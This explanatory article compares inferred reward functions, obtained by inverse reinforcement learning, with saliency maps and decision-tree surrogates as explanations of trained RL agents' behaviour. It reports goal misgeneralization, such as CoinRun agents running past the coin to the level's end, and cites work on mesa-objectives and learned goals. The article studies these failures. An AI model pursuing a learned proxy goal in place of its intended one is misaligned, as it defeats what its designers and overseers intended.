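# Inferred reward functions as explanations of a learned agent's behaviour

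## Trained policies, rewards and what an explanation is asked to do

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that train a program, called an agent, to make decisions over many steps, as in playing a video game or steering a robot. A designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing that happens, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent until it earns a high total reward. The trained agent is usually a neural network, whose parameters are hard for people to interpret. There are two broad ways to explain its behaviour. One is to describe how its actions depend on its inputs. The other is to name a reward function that it appears to maximise and derive its actions from that, much as one might explain a stranger's turns through a city by saying that she is heading for the station. The question is whether the second explains more than the first.

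In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and then tested them on levels where it was somewhere else. The agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same result from an independent replication.

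Three explanations would fit everything seen by an observer who had watched only the training levels: a reward for getting the coin, a reward for reaching the right-hand end, and a rule with no goal in it, such as "go right and jump when something is in the way". The first fails on the test levels and the other two do much better, which suggests that fitting past behaviour is a weak test of an explanation.

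### States, policies and values

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the standard formal model, the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a *state*, which contains everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. The agent takes an *action*, and the environment moves to a new state, perhaps with some randomness. A *transition* is one such step, consisting of a state, an action and the next state. A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every state. In CoinRun the policy is the trained network, which takes the pixels on the screen as input and outputs an action.

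A *reward function* $R$ assigns a number to each transition (or, in simpler versions, to each state or action). The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much less later rewards count. In Murphy's example, an agent receives a reward of 1 at the end of a task, with $\gamma = 0.99$. Its return is 0.86 if it finishes in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, so even a mild discount favours the quicker route.

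The *value* of a state, $V_\pi(s)$, is the return to expect from starting there and following policy $\pi$. The action value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect from taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ after that. An *optimal policy* is one that no other policy beats in any state. A process with finitely many states and actions always has at least one. It may have several, but they all share the same values, $V^*$ and $Q^*$, which satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

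$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{b} Q^*(s',b)\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible from then on.

A corridor of three cells gives a numerical example. Cell 3, at the right-hand end, holds a coin, and entering it ends the episode. The agent can move left or right, and moving left in cell 1 changes nothing. The policy always moves right. Let the reward be 1 for entering cell 3 and 0 for everything else, with a discount of 0.9. From cell 2 the coin is one move away, so the value of cell 2 is 1. From cell 1 the agent first has to step into cell 2, which gives no reward, so the value of cell 1 is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Moving left from either cell leaves the agent in cell 1, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Moving right is worth more than moving left in both cells, so the policy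 is optimal for this reward.

Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), every move in cells 1 and 2 would be worth exactly 1, because the agent could always come back for the coin later. A policy that wandered before collecting the coin would then be as good as one that went straight to it. Murphy makes the same point with a slightly longer corridor.

Few agents take the best action every time, and an observer who assumes that they do will have no way to accommodate a single slip. The usual remedy is to assume noisy rationality. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define the *Boltzmann-rational* policy, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

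$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{b} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,b))}$$

The number $\beta > 0$, the inverse temperature, measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. Near zero it picks almost at random, and as $\beta$ grows the policy approaches perfect maximisation. (Skalse and colleagues write the formula with the *advantage*, $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, in place of $Q^*$. The probabilities come out the same, because $V^*(s)$ is a constant within each state and cancels.) Only the gaps between action values count. In the corridor they give:

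| Cell | Value of left | Value of right | Chance of right, $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 10$ | $\beta = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.87 | over 0.999 |

At every setting the agent errs more often in cell 1 than in cell 2, because a wrong move there costs less.

### Three meanings of "the agent's reward"

People use "the agent's reward" to mean at least three different things, and arguments about reward explanations go wrong when the meaning changes partway through. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) drew the distinctions that most later work relies on, though under other names.

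The *training reward* is the function that the designer used to train the policy. In CoinRun, it gives 10 points for collecting the coin. Anyone with the training code can look it up.

An *inferred reward* is a function that someone works out afterwards from what the policy does. Methods for doing this are called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes IRL as recovering a reward function from a policy or from demonstrations of it, and notes that several functions may fit. Hubinger and colleagues call the result the behavioural objective and define it as whatever "perfect" IRL would recover. This definition leaves open how rational the observer should take the agent to be and how to choose between rewards that fit equally well. Hubinger and colleagues also point out that everything has a behavioural objective in a trivial sense. For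 example, a bottle cap perfectly maximises a reward that is 1 if it does what a bottle cap does and 0 otherwise, but that reward gives no information about bottle caps.

A *represented goal* is a goal that a network's parameters or internal activity encode and that causally influences the network's actions. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a special case, the mesa-objective, which is the criterion a network uses to choose among possible plans when it runs an internal search over them. A network could also encode a target location and steer towards it without any search. Hubinger and colleagues stress that a learned network need not have a mesa-objective. It may also have no represented goal at all.

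Training the CoinRun agent produced an actor, which is the policy itself, and a critic, which estimates the return to expect from each situation and guides the actor's learning. In further tests, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. These estimates suggest a goal of reaching the end wall. They then let the agent pass through the wall. An actor with that goal should have stopped there or turned back, but in all 114 cases the agent went through and kept moving right. The best short description of its behaviour was therefore a reward for moving right, which differs from both the training reward, which was for coins, and the goal suggested by the critic's estimates.

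Even that description is approximate. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy that could not see the coin would miss it, and their agent missed it less often. In a similar experiment reported in *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the difference may come only from skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, rather than from an interest in coins, but the data are not enough to tell.

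### Why a policy need not maximise its training reward

During training, the reward's only function is to determine how the algorithm adjusts the parameters. Once training ends, as Hubinger and colleagues observe, the agent's actions no longer depend on the training reward, only on the parameters and the current input. Because the reward shaped those parameters, there is good reason to expect the policy to score highly in situations like those in training, but much less reason to expect any particular behaviour elsewhere.

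Divergence can arise when the training situations never separate the intended reward from something that happens to accompany it. In the original CoinRun levels, getting the coin and reaching the end were the same event, so the agent could not have learned the difference from its score. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agents went for the coin far more reliably. The replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for an agent to handle coins placed anywhere.

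Separating the two is not always sufficient, though. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese placed at random within a region in the upper right corner of a maze. Heading for the corner then scored less than perfectly, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. In another of their games, the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. Agents trained with twice as many chests as keys were then tested in levels with a surplus of keys, where they went out of their way to gather every key before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn about because the agent came across them more often than the reward. Training may also simply fall short. Murphy notes that an algorithm may struggle to optimise even a correctly written reward function when rewards are rare.

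Inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour does not imply that the agent pursues the numerical reward signal for its own sake. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay about a common class of training algorithms that includes the one used to train the CoinRun agents, uses the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that would reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Saying that the corridor agent acts as if it had a reward of 1 for entering cell 3 describes its behaviour towards cell 3, and the agent need not have any representation of reward.

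### What an explanation might be for

Whether a reward function explains an agent well depends on what the explanation is for. Four purposes matter here: predicting the agent's actions in states nobody has observed, predicting them after the environment changes, identifying what inside the system causes them, and giving people something they can use.

Researchers who study explanations of machine-learning models already test the first job with *forward simulation*, which *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines as a task where someone is given an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) warns that the test becomes trivial when the explanation gives the output away. For example, a reader who has been told that the corridor agent moves right in cell 2 only has to repeat the explanation to predict that move. A better test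 is to ask about cell 1, where both the rule "always move right" and the reward for entering cell 3 give the correct answer.

Changes to the environment are a more demanding test, because the rival accounts then make different predictions. If the coin is moved to cell 1 and the agent starts in cell 2, a reward for the coin predicts a move to the left, while a reward for entering cell 3 still predicts a move to the right. If instead the coin stays where it was and the controls are swapped, so that the right-hand button moves the agent left, the rule "always press the right-hand button" and the reward for entering cell 3 give opposite predictions for the first time. Which of them is correct depends on whether the agent can adjust to the new controls, and the recordings from the old corridor contain no evidence on that. In a related test, *counterfactual simulation*, a person sees an input,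 the model's output and an explanation, and predicts what the model would do if the input were altered. This test is narrower, because it changes the model's input but not the rules of its environment.

The third job of an explanation is to identify what causes the behaviour. One network might contain only two stored entries, "right" for cell 1 and "right" for cell 2, while another locates the coin and heads for it. A coin-seeking explanation is true only of the second, but the two behave identically in the original corridor, so watching them there cannot show which is which. More generally, Hubinger and colleagues say that whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, not its input-output behaviour. This kind of accuracy is often called *faithfulness*, though usage is unsettled. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) contrasts internal faithfulness with usefulness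 for prediction, whereas *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) mentions a view that usefulness for prediction is a special case of internal faithfulness.

An explanation can be accurate but useless. A table with a row for every possible CoinRun screen would predict the agent perfectly, but nobody could read it. A reward function can be much shorter. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who formulated IRL in 2000, called it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. But their claim is about tasks, so it does not establish that a reward is the best description of a particular trained agent, which may do its task badly or do a different one. To predict behaviour from a reward, the reader must also work out which actions would earn it. That is quick in the corridor but hard in chess, where a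 beginner who knows that the reward is 1 for checkmate and 0 for everything else still cannot predict a strong program's next move.

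## Explaining an agent by how its actions depend on its inputs

An input-output account describes an agent's actions directly, so the reader does not have to derive them from a reward. It might identify the parts of the screen that affect the agent's choice, or state a rule that links the screen's contents to the agent's actions. It does not require assuming that the agent has a goal or pursues one competently. Anyone who can run the network can test the account by changing an input and seeing whether the action changes as described.

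### Gradient and perturbation saliency

A saliency map shows which parts of an input most affect a policy's output. *Gradient* methods take one of the network's outputs, $f(x)$, such as its score for moving right, and compute the derivative $\partial f / \partial x_i$ for every input pixel $x_i$. This is the rate at which the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. The map highlights the pixels with the largest derivatives.

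*Perturbation* methods make a larger change to part of the input and measure how far the output moves. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced one for agents that play Atari video games. To score a point $(i,j)$ on the current frame $I_t$, they first blur the picture around it:

$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot (1 - M(i,j)) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

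Here $A(I_t)$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame, and $M(i,j)$ is a mask of numbers between 0 and 1, largest at the chosen point and fading with distance. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel, so the new frame is blurred near the point and unchanged far from it. They then run the network on both versions and compare its *logits*, the raw scores that it converts into action probabilities:

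$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \right\rVert^2$$

The term $\pi_u(I_{1:t})$ is the list of logits after all the frames up to time $t$, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with only the last frame blurred. The score is half the sum of the squared changes in the logits. Repeating the calculation every five pixels gives a map of the whole screen.

Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur because covering a patch with a grey square, a common alternative, adds new colours and edges. Blurring the ball in Pong only makes its position less certain. They also argue that gradient maps are hard to interpret because the pixel changes a gradient describes tend to make the image less realistic.

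The corridor agent shows what the two methods can detect. Suppose that its input is six numbers: $a_1, a_2, a_3$ mark the agent's cell and $c_1, c_2, c_3$ mark the coin's, with 1 for the occupied cell and 0 elsewhere. A coin-seeking network could use the logits

$$u_{\text{right}} = (c_1 + 2c_2 + 3c_3) - (a_1 + 2a_2 + 3a_3), \qquad u_{\text{left}} = -u_{\text{right}}$$

With the agent in cell 1 and the coin in cell 3, the logit for right is 3 − 1 = 2 and the logit for left is −2, so the agent moves right. The derivative of $u_{\text{right}}$ is $i$ with respect to the coin's mark in cell $i$ and $-i$ with respect to the agent's. The gradient map is therefore strongest at cell 3 for both marks, even though the agent is in cell 1. We can compute a simple perturbation score by erasing a mark instead of blurring it. Erasing the coin changes the logits from 2 and −2 to −1 and 1, which gives a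 score of ½(3² + 3²) = 9. Erasing the agent's mark gives a score of 1.

A second network might give right a logit of 2 and left a logit of −2 whatever the input. It behaves the same as the first network in the original corridor, but both methods produce a blank map for it. Saliency can therefore distinguish two policies that can't be told apart by watching them in that corridor.

It does not distinguish between all networks. A third network could set the logit for right to $3(c_1 + c_2 + c_3) - 1$ and the logit for left to its negative, so that it moves right whenever a coin is anywhere on the screen.

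| Network | Score for erasing the coin | Score for erasing the agent's mark | Move from cell 2 if the coin is in cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0 | 0 | Right |
| Coin-seeking | 9 | 1 | Left |
| Right if any coin is visible | 9 | 0 | Right |

The coin is equally salient for the last two networks, but only one of them would follow it to cell 1.

### Spotting an overfitted agent

Greydanus and colleagues used their saliency maps to look for agents that score well for the wrong reasons. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, which indicated the move a strong expert agent was most likely to make, and trained agents to copy the expert. Control agents had the same training with random hint pixels. All the agents played at or above human baselines, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. Their saliency maps differed clearly in all three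 games tried.

They then showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one overfitted and one control, first without saliency maps and then with them, and asked each time which agent had the more robust strategy. The share who chose the control agent rose from 35.5% without the maps to 58.1% with them, while the share who chose the overfitted agent fell from 48.4% to 25.8%. In both cases, 16.1% could not tell. Every student saw the plain videos first, so part of the change may come from a second viewing. Even with the maps, about four in ten students did not pick the control agent, although the researchers had planted the flaw in a conspicuous place.

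The maps also helped diagnose agents that played badly. They showed that several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents were not tracking the ghosts they needed to avoid. Greydanus and colleagues then checked the training reward and found that being caught by a ghost earned zero rather than a penalty. This probably explains why the agents ignored the ghosts, which the maps alone did not show.

### Testing claims read off saliency maps

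Researchers often infer a strategy from a saliency map. When the Pong agent was lining up a winning shot, its map highlighted little except its own paddle. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had overfitted to a predictable opponent and was carrying out a precise series of moves against it. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims, including this one, that 11 papers had based on saliency maps. The papers gave further experimental evidence for only 3 of them. Some of the claims would be hard to test, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

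Atrey and colleagues proposed stating such claims in a standard form: a feature is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. A claim in this form implies what should happen when the feature changes. They tested three claims of their own in versions of Atari games that let them edit the game's state, not just its pixels.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks, and strong agents often dig a tunnel so that the ball bounces around behind the wall. The tunnel is salient, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at it. If so, the tunnel should stay about as salient when the wall shifts sideways. But it became less salient when Atrey and colleagues moved the wall left and more salient when they moved it right.

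The other two claims concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent was using the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it at intervals, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down. These changes reduced the agent's performance by different amounts, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its original pattern. The correlations they tabulate between the change in saliency and the change in performance are all 0.29 or lower. The agent did seem to depend on the score, but the saliency maps showed little about how.

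Enemies near the player also looked more salient, as if the agent had learned to identify them in order to avoid them. In the recordings, enemies' saliency under the perturbation method was weakly correlated with their distance from the player (−0.19 to −0.32), but the correlation largely disappeared when Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies.

None of the three claims held up, but that is a small sample from two games, and Atrey and colleagues picked behaviours that were atypical, interesting or popular. Their Breakout and enemy tests checked whether the saliency changed as predicted, not whether the behaviour did, so an agent that aims only at tunnels on one side would fail the Breakout test. They advise treating saliency maps as a source of hypotheses, not as explanations. This advice follows from the same problem as the two corridor networks with equally salient coins, so it does not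 depend on the size of the sample.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make such tests part of the method. They add up the saliency on each object, such as the ball or the bricks, and average it over a fixed set of frames. They define the agent's attention to an object as that object's share of the total, and they measure it repeatedly during training instead of interpreting a few frames from a finished agent. Because the frames stay the same, any change in the shares must come from a change in the network.

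Beylier and colleagues compared four training algorithms on Breakout. Agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn from a store of past experience, ended up with about 60% of their attention on the bricks, against about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO, which do not use such a store. When the researchers recoloured the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their score, while the A2C and PPO agents were almost unaffected. QR-DQN had scored about as well as A2C and PPO in the normal game, so the score alone would not have revealed the weakness. Recolouring the score display and the wall above it had no measurable effect on any agent.

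In another experiment, Pong had a second ball that carried no reward. The agents still gave it some attention, and in a separate test where they could play only one of the two balls, they sometimes went for the unrewarded one. An observer who knew only the training reward would have had no reason to expect this.

### Surrogate policies and the argument against rewards

A *surrogate policy* is a simpler, readable model that reproduces the agent's choices. It supplies a rule for those choices, whereas a saliency map gives only the size of an effect. An analyst records what the agent saw and did in many situations, fits the simpler model to those records, and checks how well it predicts the agent's choices in situations not used for fitting. A common choice of model is a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in an action. For the coin-seeking corridor agent, a tree could test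 whether the coin is to the agent's right, and give "right" if it is and "left" if it is not.

Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining by Imitating*, argue that people who want to understand decisions need an account of how actions depend on inputs. Their main example is a doctor who decides at each visit whether to order a brain scan for a patient who may be developing Alzheimer's disease. A reward function describes the doctor's task. It might reward an early diagnosis and penalise each scan. To explain one particular scan from this function, a reader would have to work out the best plan for every way the illness might develop. Methods that infer rewards also typically assume that the doctor's choices are optimal for some reward and that the doctor's beliefs about the patient are unbiased, while a direct account of the choices needs neither assumption.

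Their own method, INTERPOLE, represents the doctor's belief $b$ as a set of probabilities for normal functioning, mild impairment and dementia, which test results update. Each action $a$ has a point $\mu_a$ among the possible beliefs, and the doctor is more likely to take an action when the current belief is close to its point:

$$\pi(a \mid b) = \frac{\exp(-\eta \lVert b - \mu_a \rVert^2)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(-\eta \lVert b - \mu_{a'} \rVert^2)}$$

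The formula resembles the one for a Boltzmann-rational policy, with $\eta$ in the role of $\beta$. But it uses distances between beliefs instead of action values, so the reader can interpret it without solving a planning problem. On a diagram of the possible beliefs, a line separates those at which the doctor tends to order a scan from those at which the doctor tends not to.

Hüyük and colleagues fitted the model to the records of 1,737 patients and used it to examine individual decisions. The results suggested, for example, that 6.5% of the patients had been scanned later than they should have been. They also showed nine clinicians the model's decision boundaries and a reward function inferred from the same records, and seven preferred the decision boundaries. This preference does not show that the boundaries helped the clinicians understand or predict the decisions better.

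In *POETREE*, Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022) fitted decision trees to similar records. Each question in a tree is about something the doctor could observe, such as a dementia rating or the result of the last scan. A summary of the patient's history carries over from one visit to the next, so the tree that applies to a patient can change over time. The resulting policy is easy to put into words. The doctor keeps ordering scans while the diagnosis is in doubt and stops once it is confirmed.

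A surrogate explains an agent only to the extent that it matches the agent's behaviour. Given one visit with a scan and one without, the POETREE model rates the scan as more likely at the correct visit 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. INTERPOLE and POETREE both modelled human clinicians from fixed records, whereas an analyst studying a trained network could test the surrogate on as many new inputs as necessary. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how closely a tree could match a network. The argument that rewards are too indirect applies equally to networks.

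### Different methods give different accounts

A readable account has to leave out most of the detail in a policy, and the policy does not determine what to leave out.

In the corridor, erasing the coin gave a score of 9, and erasing the agent's mark gave 1. Suppose the analyst instead spreads the coin evenly over the three cells, as a heavy blur would. The logit for right then falls only from 2 to 1, which gives a score of 1. Spreading out the agent's mark also gives 1. The coin therefore scores nine times as high as the agent's position when the baseline, the input that stands for missing information, is an empty corridor, but the two score the same when the baseline is a blurred corridor. Both results are correct because they measure the effects of different changes.

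The same thing happens with real agents. Beylier and colleagues mainly used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output back through the network's layers and divides it among the inputs. In their Pong experiments, it put more of the total on the balls, paddles and scores than the alternatives did. A gradient method, a smoothed version of it and the perturbation method of Greydanus and colleagues each put over 60% on the background. Beylier and colleagues took this as a reason to prefer relevance propagation, but nobody has a correct map to compare the results with, and a map that matches human expectations may not be the more accurate one. They also found that doubling the ball's size increased the attention to it even before training, so part of what they measured comes from the picture rather than from what the agent learned. Their broader findings varied less between methods,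 and all four methods indicated that the DQN and QR-DQN agents relied heavily on the bricks.

A surrogate depends on the kind of model the analyst chooses. In the original corridor, a tree that always gives "right" fits the records as well as the tree that tests for the coin, and an analyst who prefers small trees would choose it even if the network were seeking coins. Pace and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared POETREE with INTERPOLE. Doctors order few scans for healthy patients, many for patients with mild impairment and few again after a diagnosis of dementia. INTERPOLE could not represent this pattern because it gives each action a single connected region of beliefs. In a simulation where the true rule was to treat anyone with a positive test in the last three time steps, POETREE recovered the rule and INTERPOLE did not.

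Two input-output accounts of the same general form can disagree about the same agent. Hüyük and colleagues simulated a doctor who overestimated the reliability of a test. Their method, INTERPOLE, correctly found that the doctor declared patients healthy at about 90% confidence. A method that assumed the doctor knew the test's true reliability put the figure at about 70%, although the two models predicted similar behaviour. Input-output accounts are therefore not preferable merely because several reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

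### When the usual means stop working

Suppose a wall now blocks the way from cell 2 to cell 3, and a new passage leads from the left of cell 1 round to the coin. A saliency map from the old corridor may show that the coin affects the agent's choice, but not whether the agent would take the passage. The tree that tests the coin's position gives an action for any input, including the new layout. The coin is still to the right, so the tree predicts that the agent will push against the wall. By contrast, a reward for reaching the coin predicts that the agent will take the detour, if it can find it.

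The tree could be right. In an experiment included in Atrey and colleagues' survey, Annasamy and Sycara put an extra pellet beside a path that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet and repeated its old moves. When they inverted the triangular formation of ships in Space Invaders, their agent kept shooting from the left, as before, and failed to clear them. A list of learned moves describes these agents better than a reward for eating pellets or clearing ships would. But other agents might have changed course. A map or tree made before the change could look the same for both kinds of agent, because it does not show which outcome, if any, the agent would keep pursuing by other means.

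## Inferring a reward function from a trained agent's behaviour

An analyst needs to know which outcomes an agent pursues to predict whether it will take a detour. A reward function can describe these outcomes, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the usual way to infer one. An IRL method takes a record of the agent's states and actions and a model of the environment. It assumes a *planner*, a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour, and searches for rewards that would make the recorded behaviour likely under that rule. Maximum entropy IRL returns one set of reward weights, Bayesian IRL returns a probability for each candidate reward, and adversarial IRL usually returns a neural network.

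### Maximum entropy IRL

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from *features*, which are numbers that describe each state. They assume that the reward of a state is a weighted sum of its features. If $f_\zeta$ is the total of the features along a path $\zeta$, and $\theta$ is the list of weights, the reward of the whole path is $\theta \cdot f_\zeta$. In an environment without randomness, their planner chooses paths with probability

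$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)}$$

where $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible paths. Many distributions over paths have the same average feature totals as the agent's behaviour. This one has the highest entropy among them, which means that it adds no preferences between paths beyond those the averages require.

To fit the weights, the analyst first averages the feature totals over the agent's recorded paths, which gives $\tilde f$. The next step is to compute the totals that the model expects under its current weights. Each weight then moves in proportion to the difference:

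$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\left(\tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta\right)$$

The step size $\eta$ is a small positive number. If the agent visits a kind of state more often than the model predicts, the update increases the weights on that state's features. The updates continue until the two sets of totals match.

In the three-cell corridor, let the features be the number of visits to each cell, counting the starting position. The agent starts in cell 1, gets two moves, and always moves right, so its totals are (1, 1, 1). With all weights at zero, each of the four possible paths has probability 0.25, and the expected totals are (2, 0.75, 0.25). Subtracting these from the agent's totals gives (−1, 0.25, 0.75), which become the new weights with a step size of 1.

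| Path | Visits to cells 1, 2, 3 | Probability before | Reward after update | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Right, left | 2, 1, 0 | 0.25 | −1.75 | 0.12 |
| Left, right | 2, 1, 0 | 0.25 | −1.75 | 0.12 |
| Left, left | 3, 0, 0 | 0.25 | −3 | 0.04 |

A second update raises the probability of the agent's path to 0.83. No finite weights can raise it to 1, so if the agent never makes a mistake, the weights keep growing until the analyst stops updating them or adds a penalty for large weights.

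The inferred reward penalises cell 1 and favours cell 3, but it has no term for the coin because none of the features referred to it. If an analyst had instead used the single feature "the agent is in the coin's cell", the inferred reward would have been for reaching the coin. Both rewards can fit the original recordings as closely as we like, but they imply different behaviour once the coin moves. The choice of features therefore determines part of the explanation before fitting begins.

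Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a map with over 300,000 road segments. Listing every path was impossible, so they worked backwards from the possible end points to get the probability of each turn, then forwards from the start to get the expected number of visits to each segment. They used 22 features, such as miles of each road type and the number of left turns. On 7,403 held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared an average of 78.79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.38% for a model that picked the fastest route. The weights are also easy to interpret, because they can be converted into the number of seconds a driver would give up to avoid a particular kind of turn.

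A maximum-entropy planner distributes its choices differently from a Boltzmann-rational one. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share a first road before they split. A Boltzmann-rational driver chooses between two equally good roads at A, so the three routes get 50%, 25% and 25% of the trips. Under maximum entropy, each route gets a third. If a driver used all three equally often, an analyst who assumed maximum entropy would infer no preference, but one who assumed Boltzmann rationality would infer that the driver preferred the shared road.

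### Bayesian IRL

A single answer hides how much the record leaves open. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that keeps returning to a state from which it might move on to any of three others. A high reward in more than one place would explain this. They therefore start with a *prior*, a probability for each reward function before seeing the agent, and update it with Bayes' theorem:

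$$P(R \mid O) \propto P(R) \prod_i \pi_\beta(a_i \mid s_i, R)$$

Here $O$ is the record of states $s_i$ and actions $a_i$, and $\pi_\beta$ is the Boltzmann-rational policy for the reward $R$. The result, called the *posterior*, gives higher probability to rewards that were plausible beforehand and that make the recorded actions likely.

Suppose an analyst considers three candidate rewards for the corridor, each with a prior of one third. The first gives 1 for entering cell 3, the second gives 1 for any move that ends in cell 1, and the third gives 0 for everything. With $\beta = 10$, the analyst sees the agent move right in cell 1 and then right in cell 2. Under the first reward, these actions have probabilities of 0.71 and 0.87, so the run has a probability of 0.62. Under the second, the run's probability is almost zero. Under the third, each action has a probability of 0.5, so the run's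 is 0.25. The posterior is therefore 71% for the first reward, almost nothing for the second and 29% for the third. A second identical run raises the first reward's posterior to 86%. If two rewards gave the same action probabilities everywhere, they would keep their prior ratio however many runs the analyst watched.

Realistic problems have too many possible reward functions to list. Ramachandran and Amir sample them with an algorithm called PolicyWalk, which starts from a random reward function and repeatedly proposes a small change to it. It always accepts a change that raises the posterior, and accepts one that lowers it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old. Over many steps, it visits reward functions roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. The analyst can then report the average of the visited reward functions, or show several that differ.

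The prior matters when data are scarce. For many practical problems, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior under which most rewards are negligible, and for problems with a few goal states, one that favours values near the two extremes. They tested the method on simulated agents, including one trained by reinforcement learning and stopped slightly short of optimal behaviour. With a uniform prior, the inferred rewards were closer to the true ones than those from an earlier IRL algorithm. One of the method's assumptions is that the agent is trying to maximise a reward. They knew this was true of their simulated agents, but whether it is true of an arbitrary trained network is part of what the analyst wants to find out. The posterior gives only the relative probabilities of different rewards, and assigns no probability to the possibility that none of them describes the agent.

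### Adversarial IRL

Adversarial IRL replaces the hand-picked features with neural networks. It alternates between training an initially unskilled policy, the *novice*, and training a *discriminator*, which estimates the probability that a transition came from the original agent, the *expert*, instead of the novice. The novice receives reward for transitions that the discriminator attributes to the expert. As the novice improves, the discriminator has to find subtler differences between the two.

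The discriminator has a fixed form:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s') + \pi_N(a \mid s)}$$

Here $\pi_N$ is the novice's policy. Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2022), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning Models via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the learned score $f$ as

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s,a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The network $g$ is the reward term, and the network $h$ supplies a shaping term. Shaping of this form changes the score of individual steps but not which policies are optimal.

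In the corridor, let $g$ be 1 for entering cell 3 and 0 otherwise, and let $h$ be the cell values from the earlier example, which are 0.9 for cell 1, 1 for cell 2, and 0 for cell 3, where the episode ends. The total $f$ is then 0 for moving right from either cell 1 or cell 2. Moving left scores 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.09 in cell 1 and 0.81 − 1 = −0.19 in cell 2. The shaping term therefore makes $f$ penalise each mistake as it happens, even though $g$ rewards only reaching the coin.

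Reading $f$ on its own would tell us little about goals. If the discriminator were ideal and saw equal numbers of transitions from both policies, it would satisfy

$$\exp f(s,a,s') = \pi_E(a \mid s)\,\frac{d_E(s)}{d_N(s)}$$

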